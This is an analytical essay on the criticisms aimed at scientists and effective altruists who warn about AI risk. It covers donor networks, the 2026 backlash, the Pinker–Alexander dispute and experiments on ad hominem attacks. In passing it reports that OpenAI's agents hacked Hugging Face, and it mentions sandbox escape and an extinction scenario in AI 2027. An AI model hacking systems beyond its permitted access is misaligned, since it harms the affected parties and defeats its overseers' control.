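Effective altruism grew out of the work of Oxford philosophers, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who urged people to give where the evidence showed a donation would do the most good. At first that mainly meant health in poor countries. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) notes that the top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator popular in the movement, still all worked in that field. Some members came to think that preventing a catastrophe could do even more good, because it would also protect everyone who might live afterwards. This view, called longtermism, led many of them to focus on AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* objects that the movement tries to turn enormously complex moral choices into equations.

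Most of the money for AI safety came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They gave it through Open Philanthropy, which began funding research on AI risk when few other donors would and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list on the movement's forum, estimates that it gave $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. Longview Philanthropy, the next funder on the list, gave $60 million in 2025.

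Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another of the movement's biggest donors. His exchange collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had said he was getting rich to give the money away, so critics could blame the movement's philosophy as well as him.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the movement. Sutskever, Hinton's former student, also voted to remove him. OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the dismissal, and by the company's account the firm attributed it to a breakdown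 of trust, not to concern about product safety.

### The charges against the movement

Andreessen called concern about AI risk a cult in June 2023, in the same essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, that made the guilt and bootlegger charges. He compared this concern to millenarian movements, which expect a sudden transformation of the world that a devoted few will bring about or survive. He copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted AI into it in square brackets, so that "fundamental transformation of society" became the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that believers await became AI bans and airstrikes on data centres.

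The definition is broad enough to include Andreessen, because he expects AI to make "everything we care about better", which would also be a fundamental transformation of society. The call for airstrikes came from Yudkowsky, who argued in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Hinton and Bengio have not proposed anything similar.

Later versions go into the history of the rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with effective altruism. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science" in that community, and argues that this history matters now that its alumni are asking the public to trust them on AI. That is a fair question to raise about their testimony, but the history has no bearing on whether an AI agent can escape a sandbox.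 A group that has handled abuse badly should expect outsiders to ask how it treats internal criticism, especially if its members want a say in government.

In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) goes much further and calls everyone else who works on AI safety "a smokescreen for this core group". No evidence could count against this claim, because a researcher with no connection to Berkeley would just be considered a better smokescreen.

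Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, trace the wish to build AGI to a set of ideologies they call TESCREAL, and trace those ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics of the early twentieth century. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they invented the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for an online magazine. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, spells it out as "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism". The first four are movements that hope to improve or transcend human nature through technology.

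Gebru and Torres have a wider target than Andreessen does, because they also criticize the people racing to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* opens with company chiefs who promise utopia, and singles out Altman's talk of needing seven trillion dollars. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system with a defined job, but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything. That argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and Hinton could accept it. Using the movement's ancestry to show that the danger is imaginary, however, is the genetic fallacy. The ancestry might help explain whose interests the movement overlooks, but someone would still have to identify the oversight.

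Torres has a more serious objection to longtermism, which is that it can make almost any present sacrifice look small. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom took a cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future human lives and asked what it would be worth to reduce the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives in expectation.

Anyone who acted on that sum alone could justify great harm to people alive today. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that effective altruists are fond of wild thought experiments, and denies that looking for meaning outside religion is sinister. Atheists have tried to improve the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and if that makes a community a religion, the essay says, "I'm all for religion".

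The warnings from Hinton and Bengio don't depend on Bostrom's calculation about future people. With eight billion people now living, a 10% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 800 million lives, so someone can reject longtermism and still find that risk unacceptable.

If ideology divided the two sides, one would expect them to disagree mainly about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. This evidence is limited, because podcast guests give the reasons they want the public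 to hear, and because the models had to infer the more than 40% of value judgements that speakers left unstated.

Politico made a charge that is easier to check in its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow on staff. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI developers to have a licence. Open Philanthropy had also granted $15.5 million that spring to the think tank RAND, where a researcher circulated a licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet".

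Critics worried that the donors had a stake in the outcome. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships "a conflict of interest". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences would entrench the largest companies. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several new AI policy groups had appeared in the capital, most of them linked to effective altruism.

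Horizon's director answered that it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that it did not expect any particular worldview. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June, which fits poorly with the idea that the network was lobbying on the company's behalf.

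The money and the job placements are real, and David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of Congress's ethics office, asked for full disclosure of who pays the fellows, which is the obvious remedy. A senator cannot judge from any of this whether the fellows' advice was wrong.

In November 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Sacks argued that this "propaganda money" explained why only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83% of people in China.

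The comparison does not support that conclusion. Stanford's AI Index published the same two figures in 2025 alongside 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, and a campaign aimed at Washington is unlikely to have changed Dutch opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better argument. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". If the donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably share their main fear.

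### The two kinds of charge compared

| | Charges against the senior scientists | Charges against effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Named individuals, above all Hinton | A movement, its donors and anyone near them |
| What critics deny | Mostly judgement: the scientist is out of his field, guilty, old or a bad forecaster | Mostly independence: members believe what the group believes or what donors pay for |
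| Evidence offered | Interviews, biography, shareholdings, the radiology forecast | Grants, shared staff, FTX, abuse in the community, likeness to a religion |
| How to rebut it | Check the dates, the record or the text of the proposal | Show that people outside the network reached the same view, or that the money did not change anyone's opinion |
| Does one rebuttal protect others? | Seldom: Hinton's resignation from Google reveals nothing about Bengio's motives | Partly: outsiders' agreement supports the belief, but no member's good conduct clears the group |

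Critics can also embarrass a movement more easily than a person. If a movement contains 300 organisations, each with a 1% chance of a serious scandal in a given year, the chance of at least one scandal that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so its critics will nearly always have a fresh example, even if each organisation is well run. Bankman-Fried's fraud did far more harm than most scandals, but it was one case, and thousands of other people had taken up the movement's ideas without committing fraud.

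The cult charge does have a respectable core, which is that members may have got their opinions from one another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that disciples who accept whatever a guru tells them add nothing to his word. In the example of the town and its bridge, one engineer's warning raised the probability of corrosion from 10% to 47%. If a second engineer inspects the cables herself and also raises the alarm, the town can multiply its odds by eight again:

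(1/9) × 8 × 8 = 64/9, a probability of about 88%.

If she is only relying on the first engineer's judgment, the probability stays at 47%. A hundred worried people who all learned about AI from Yudkowsky's essays should move a listener much less than a hundred who worked it out separately.

Hinton matters so much to both sides because his reasons for changing his mind were mainly technical and owe little to effective altruism. Bengio's view is less independent, because he drew partly on Russell's book and on Hinton's argument. The two laureates' agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one laureate's view alone, but somewhat weaker than two fully independent views.

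Several cases do not fit the table. Ng, Andreessen and Whittaker questioned Hinton's independence by suggesting that he was serving companies or his own investments. Conversely, Gyges dismisses Yudkowsky as "a fan fiction author", which accuses an individual on the other side of lacking expertise. It is reasonable to question Yudkowsky's expertise, since he has no degree and taught himself the subject. Bankman-Fried's case was also personal, since a jury judged his own conduct.

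The last row has exceptions too. Grace's surveys can be used to defend every scientist at once against the claim that hardly anyone in the field is worried. Alexander pointed to Hinton and Bengio to defend other people against the theory that AI safety is a corporate plot. The two laureates' independence supports the belief, but it cannot show that any particular Coefficient Giving grantee would say the same thing without the grant.

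### Connecting the scientists to the movement

Some critics discount the scientists' independence from effective altruism by treating them as recruits. Andreessen wrote that the cult had "pulled in" some "actual industry experts", but he did not name them or explain how it happened. Real connections between senior scientists and effective altruism can be found.

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million a few months before the group organised the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, organised both the 2023 letter asking for a pause and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Open Philanthropy also funded research by two of the scientists' own groups, giving about $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's centre at Berkeley and $2.4 million in 2017 for safety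 research at Bengio's institute in Montreal and at McGill.

LawZero depends on some of the same people. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences among the donors behind its first $30 million. According to Fortune, the Gates Foundation was also a backer by January 2026. When LawZero announced a later grant, it put the total at more than $35 million and directed readers to the donor list on its website.

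The dates make it unlikely that this money bought anyone's opinion. Russell was warning about superintelligence in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy funded his centre. Bengio's institute took the 2017 grant, but by his own account he spent another five years believing the danger was remote. LawZero received its money after he had changed his mind.

Donors can still affect the debate by choosing whom to support. A scientist who already agrees with Moskovitz gets a staff and a press office, while an equally able one who disagrees has to look for money elsewhere. That is a good reason not to judge the balance of expert opinion by who appears in the news. Industry money works the same way and there is far more of it, so a listener who allows for the influence of donors should also allow for the influence of LeCun's company.

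The connection was visible in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief senators in private (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Cotra was there as the independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but she had earlier spent years at Open Philanthropy. A critic could accurately say that Hinton briefed senators alongside one of the movement's allies and one of its former grant-makers.

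It is harder to say what follows from that. Cotra's findings concerned events that OpenAI had itself disclosed, so senators could compare the two accounts. The organisers had not scheduled anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which does not fit the theory that the companies controlled the event. Hinton had also held his views for more than three years by then. A better complaint would be that all three speakers were worried, and that senators would have learned more if someone like LeCun had been there to respond to the speakers.

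### Who promoted the backlash of September 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September set off the largest wave of these charges so far. Within days, the researcher Parker Thayer called Coxon's posts the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI, and Musk replied that the groundwork for this "psy op" had been laid long before. According to Ough (2026) in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Thayer's evidence was that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread the posts within minutes, that these people shared funders with the AI companies, and that Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic.

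People who share a worry tend to follow one another online, so they would have spread such a post quickly without any plan. If anything, the investments are evidence against a coordinated campaign. Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and people campaigning for Anthropic's shareholders would be unlikely to start by publicly calling the company reckless.

Two weeks later, the newsletter Model Republic published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, then sorted them into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third attacked the testing group METR. A fourth argued that existing liability law could replace regulation, which is a policy argument rather than an attack on anyone. Tweets in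 all nine categories increased sharply after Coxon resigned.

Johnston found that much of the posting came from overlapping groups of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations. He names Andreessen's firm and two industry-affiliated advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found heavy posting from people with no known link to the industry, and even from a few on the left who see the fear as industry hype.

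Johnston has a stake in this dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He also searched only for accounts that were pushing one message, then found that they were pushing it together. A similar search for accounts worried about AI would presumably have found a spike on the same days and many shared funders. Without that comparison, his charts cannot distinguish a coordinated campaign from many people reacting to the same news. He partly concedes this, writing that the safety side also has well-funded groups and that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

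That sentence is a fair warning about whom to trust. As a defence, it would be tu quoque, because one campaign could be right about AI even if both were well funded.

None of the four lines of attack that Johnston describes is about guilt, age or a Nobel laureate speaking outside his field. When AI risk became front-page news, the people trying to discredit it mainly attacked the movement and its organisations. Huang attacked Hinton's predictions in the same weeks, but his target was one man's record, so he needed different evidence.

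### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, argued that autumn with Scott Alexander, partly about AI and partly about whether Pinker had been attacking ideas or people. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario with two endings, in one of which a superintelligence exterminates humanity. On 20 September he challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He complained that Pinker had said, or had boosted others who said, that people who fear AI do so because they are male, cannot be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles", and deserve to be "laughed out of the room".

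In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate because he said such contests reward clever retorts, and he apologised for any accidental offence. He wrote that he had never criticised Alexander or called him names. He stood by calling most doomer scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips, and said that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

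He is right about that distinction, but it does not fully answer the complaint. Most of the remarks Alexander listed were about a group, and a person can repeat an insult to a group without naming any of its members. Alexander had also accused him of boosting other people's remarks, which is easy to do on social media and then forget. The remarks about sex and lifestyle, whoever first made them, are about the people and contain no claims about AI that a reader could check.

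Pinker's main argument is about intelligence itself. He holds that it is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, so it makes no sense to imagine a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He adds that any such mechanism is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needed only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He added that researchers have found a general factor of ability in rats and primates as well as people, and that the language models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and making political forecasts. His reply works well against the claim that there is nothing to extrapolate, but less well against the point about experiments, because even a more intelligent chemist has to wait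 for a reaction to finish.

Alexander then turned to Pinker's record. In a 2022 debate, Pinker had doubted that larger models would get past simple failures, such as failing to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander pointed out, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This record is a reason to discount what Pinker says AI will be unable to do. But Alexander also attacked Pinker personally, at least as openly as Pinker had ever attacked anyone, when he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would like to watch him squirm on a stage.

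Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and observes that the year its team considered most likely was about to begin. This criticism too is about a forecasting record, and Pinker fairly reports that the team's median forecasts were later. He also notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". The joke is about the numbers and would apply equally to Hinton's.

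Robbins, who writes in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, noticed that the two men had little left to disagree about. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban.

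## Experiments on what attacks do to a scientist's credibility

Whether a charge is fair doesn't determine whether it persuades people. Psychologists test which charges work by showing people the same scientific claim with and without an attack on the scientist, then comparing how much they believe it. Nobody seems to have published such a test involving a scientist who warns about AI. The closest experiments use invented researchers who talk about foot powder, climate change or vaccines, so any predictions they offer about Hinton and Bengio rest on analogy.

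### Motives, conduct and training

The most useful comparison comes from Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They gave 439 American college students 24 short scientific claims, half of them fillers to hide the purpose of the study. In one of the other 12, a Dr Martinez at the University of Oklahoma claimed that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each student saw six of the 12 claims alone and six with a criticism attached, and rated each claim itself from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states. The table gives the average loss of support across all 12 claims, with the criticisms of Martinez as examples of the wording.

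| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His university has very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Many colleagues feel he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

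The first four criticisms had a moderate effect, with a Cohen's d (the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores) between 0.39 and 0.65. The last two had a Cohen's d of 0.11 or less, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

An attack over a consulting fee did about as much damage as one over a missing control group or an official finding of fraud, although Barnes and colleagues had expected a flaw in the data to matter more than a purely personal attack. Accusing Martinez of faking the data in question, which attacks both him and his research, did no more damage to the claim than the missing control group alone. The researchers suggest that one serious attack may destroy most of the trust people have, so a second can do little more damage. They also point to a common division of trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, since only the attacks on benevolence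 and integrity succeeded.

If this holds for AI, Andreessen's phrase "paid to be doomers" should hurt Bengio more than Marx's complaint about expertise hurts Hinton. But Martinez's fee gave him a reason to say what he said, whereas Hinton's shares in Cohere give him a reason not to warn about AI. The charge of being paid to warn should therefore hurt Hinton less, if the audience notices the difference.

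The remark about Martinez's university also poorly matches the charge that Hinton speaks outside his field. Nobody doubts Hinton's training, and the experiment did not include a distinguished scientist speaking about another subject. The evidence for the criticisms also varied. A National Science Foundation team had found the fraud, whereas the sloppiness was only something colleagues "feel". A critic who can cite a documented error, such as the radiology forecast, might do more damage to a scientist's reputation for competence.

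*Attacking science on social media* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) reports two exploratory studies on topics about which people already had opinions: homeopathy, genetically modified organisms, crime by refugees and childhood vaccination. Participants read Facebook posts making a scientific claim, with comments that attacked the research methods, the researchers' expertise or their motives, or said that the topic was too complex. How participants judged the comments, claims and sources depended on their existing attitudes. Comments about motives were particularly damaging to the researchers' trustworthiness, which fits the earlier result. The kind of criticism affected belief in the claim only when the commenter was an expert. If that holds for AI, LeCun's choice of argument should affect belief more than an anonymous account's.

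### Insults and what they cost the attacker

Insults seem to reduce trust in a scientist more than belief in the scientist's claims. In a German experiment, 1,246 people read posts by two invented scientists. Some also saw comments from strangers who mocked the scientist's looks or asked which fake university the scientist had attended. These readers rated the scientists' trustworthiness at 3.39 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.65 among people who saw no comments (d = 0.32). They were no less likely to believe one scientist's claim that rising carbon dioxide threatens human nutrition, but this may be because the claim appeared later in the questionnaire, away from the insults. By analogy, words such as "doomer" and "deluded" should make people trust their targets somewhat less without changing many minds about AI.

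Attacks on scientists as a group may do even less. Egelhofer (2023), in *How Politicians' Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions*, showed 548 Austrians the Twitter page of an invented politician who shared news stories about research on electric cars and women's leadership. In one version he accused the scientists of lying, in another he accused the journalists, and in a third he attacked neither. Average trust in scientists was 4.87 out of 7 after the attack on them and 4.95 without any attack, a difference that chance could easily explain.

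The attacks hurt the politician's reputation more than the scientists'. Across the two attacks, his trustworthiness rating fell from 3.71 to 3.05 (d = 0.42), and participants also found him less authentic. But participants with the strongest anti-elitist attitudes, who distrust politicians, journalists and academics, found him more trustworthy and authentic when he attacked. They may also have believed the research less, though the evidence for this was borderline.

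This predicts that a critic who calls everyone who fears AI a cultist will lose support among most listeners and gain it among those who already resent experts. A critic who mainly wants to win over people who resent experts therefore has a reason to keep making the attack. Hinton faces the same trade-off, since most of a general audience might think less of him for insulting Trump. Egelhofer cautions that an attack on a specific scientist might have worked better than one on the whole profession, because people form opinions of individuals quickly and on little information.

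*Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments in which people read short dialogues and rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the second speaker's reply was. As the researchers expected, personal attacks seemed less unreasonable when they looked like legitimate doubts about the first speaker's authority. Huang's line about Hinton's predictions also takes the form of a doubt about authority, but it raises a fair question, unlike the disguised insults in the dialogues.

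### Conduct that contradicts the message

Andreessen also accused people who warn about AI of not acting in line with their words. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested a similar charge against climate researchers. In two large online surveys, they randomly gave each participant one of 18 descriptions of a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home or take public transport. A large personal carbon footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and participants' stated willingness to follow the advice, even among people who thought climate change was important.

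Other scientists have taken this result seriously. *The relevance of sustainable laboratory practices* cites the higher credibility of carbon-conscious researchers as a reason for laboratories to change their habits. *The Need for Sustainability, Equity, and International Exchange*, by early-career environmental psychologists, warns that if researchers fly to conferences while asking the public to change, others could exploit the inconsistency.

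In 2019 Attari and her colleagues found that a speaker's large carbon footprint also lowered support for the policies the speaker recommended. Speakers regained much of their credibility if they had since reduced their footprint. The charge of hypocrisy should therefore do most damage to a chief executive who warns of extinction while training larger models. Hinton is more like the speakers who had cut their footprint because he left Google, although he kept his shares in Cohere, which weakens the comparison. Keeping them is also a less direct contradiction than a climate researcher's frequent flying, because Hinton does not tell his listeners to sell their shares in AI companies.

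No experiment closely matches the guilt charge. The two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists may lose credibility when they acknowledge their values in public. The effect depended partly on whether listeners shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion seemed to go against those values. When Bengio speaks of fear for his grandchild, he reveals a value that nearly everyone shares, so he should lose little credibility.

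There is only weak evidence on how attacks on a scientist's age affect credibility. *Public perception of scientists*, an experiment on which traits make people trust a scientist, concludes that sociodemographic characteristics did not act as strongly negative cues. This is some reason to expect remarks about Hinton's "autumn-years" to have little effect, but readers may react differently to a jibe than to a biography.

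### Taking a side

Many scientists fear that they will lose the public's trust if they recommend a policy. John Kotcher saw this fear during four years as a communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. He and colleagues at George Mason University later tested whether it was justified, in an experiment published in 2017. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, by one of those colleagues, describes how they asked Americans in the summer of 2014 to read a biography of Dr Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and a single Facebook post by him. The post came in six versions, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy.

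The sample of 1,235 people was nationally representative. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson became less credible in only one version, where he called for new nuclear power plants. He kept his credibility when he urged people to act, and even when he recommended limits on carbon dioxide from power plants.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), a later study by some of the same researchers, compared four issues: flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. It found that proposing a solution raised scientists' credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The result depended partly on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

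Advocacy alone should therefore do little harm to Hinton's and Bengio's credibility, so opponents would gain more by attacking an unpopular proposal than by complaining that scientists have entered politics. Support for incident reporting or safety tests resembles Wilson's support for carbon limits. A demand to prohibit superintelligence could reduce their credibility, as support for building nuclear power plants reduced Wilson's, though nobody has run that comparison.

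Advocacy that doesn't damage a scientist's credibility may still achieve little. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, asked 2,856 Americans to read about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the scientist's involvement did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling.

Partisan statements are riskier. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment in which only some participants learned of the endorsement. Learning of it reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and, to a smaller extent, in American scientists generally. The estimated effect was −0.13 on their ratings of how well informed scientists are and −0.16 on their ratings of how unbiased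 scientists are. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

Hinton's insult to Trump probably did similar harm, reducing his credibility with Trump's supporters more than it raised it among opponents. The 400 or so scientists whose letter appeared the same day might also have lost some credibility. One man's insult may reflect less on his profession than a leading journal's endorsement does, but its rudeness could add to the harm.

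### Ranges, guesses and admitted mistakes

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that communicating uncertainty about a number only slightly reduced people's trust in the number and its source. This bears on whether Hinton's uncertainty about his p(doom) discredits him, as his critics might expect. In four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, people read short news-style texts about subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some texts gave a single figure, some added a numerical range, and others said in words that the figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell mostly when the text expressed it in words. Their prior beliefs about the subject affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

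*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and a sample of 10,519. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source. Saying that the number was uncertain without quantifying the uncertainty could lower trust in both.

These results suggest that "10% to 20%" damages Hinton's credibility less than "a wild guess" does. The comparison is imperfect because a statistical office can explain how it calculated a range around an infection rate, while Hinton's range is a judgement with no data behind it. Each participant also saw only one estimate, whereas Hinton has given several different figures.

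Research on scientists who correct themselves is more encouraging for Hinton. In 2016 Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek found that people judge scientists more by how they handle their results than by whether the results hold up. *Facets of Trust in Science*, by Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues, built on that work with a survey of 564 Austrians and found that people can see researchers as ethical and competent despite inconsistent results. Hinton's frank account of his radiology mistake should therefore help him more than claiming that he was misunderstood. But these findings may not fully apply to him, because failed replications are a normal part of research and his forecast came with confident advice to hospitals.

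### Who delivers a warning about AI

Some experiments about AI have begun to vary who delivers the message, but none has tested an attack on that person. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one or nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

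The positive texts raised ratings by 20.5 points and the negative ones lowered them by 29.4. The messenger barely mattered, as a negative text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. Of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, only the preference for an AI-enabled fridge depended on the messenger, and that could easily be chance. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority.

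A study of authorship labels found similar results. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages changed opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the size of the change, even though almost everyone believed them. Readers may rely less on who wrote a text when it supplies an argument. That would limit the damage from any attack on Hinton, at least among people who have read his arguments and not just his estimate of the risk.

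Only a few tests involve catastrophe, and they are less rigorous. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to react to a script as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script argued for taking catastrophic risk seriously because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

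For the second round, the firm replaced the three company chiefs with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them. The groups were small, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Participants had also supported specific safety rules in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Still, the result suggests that attacking the speaker is less effective against a warning that, like the scientists' letter of October 2026, is based on an event people can check.

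An activist's warning can also persuade, at least when the audience is sympathetic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event that included a talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. No self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The survey had no control group and cannot separate the effect of Soares himself from that of his arguments or the rest of the event.

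Other studies leave the same gap. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people but varied the kind of harm instead of the speaker. Hoes and Gilardi had done the same with headlines. Field's reading experiment used a different text for each author, so it could not isolate the effect of Russell's name.

The most relevant design is from a Chinese experiment in which 635 adults spent 40 seconds reading a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the raw data. The published description gives no results, but the data could show whether people believe scientists more than companies. A similar experiment could easily add an attack on one of the sources.

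### Answering an attack, or preparing people for it

Scientists under attack have to decide whether a reply will help or only spread the charge. In 2019, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch ran six experiments with 1,773 participants to test replies to people who deny scientific findings, mainly about vaccination. Some replies corrected the facts, and others exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, such as demanding impossible certainty. Both kinds reduced the damage, but combining them worked no better than using one. Leaving the denier unanswered had the worst effect.

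Hinton used both kinds of reply against Ng when he cited his own resignation from Google and spoke of a "conspiracy theory". The experiments suggest that mentioning the resignation alone would have worked just as well, without the insult. Ng was also making an argument about competition, and a reply that treats a reasonable opponent as a denier could fail for reasons these experiments did not test.

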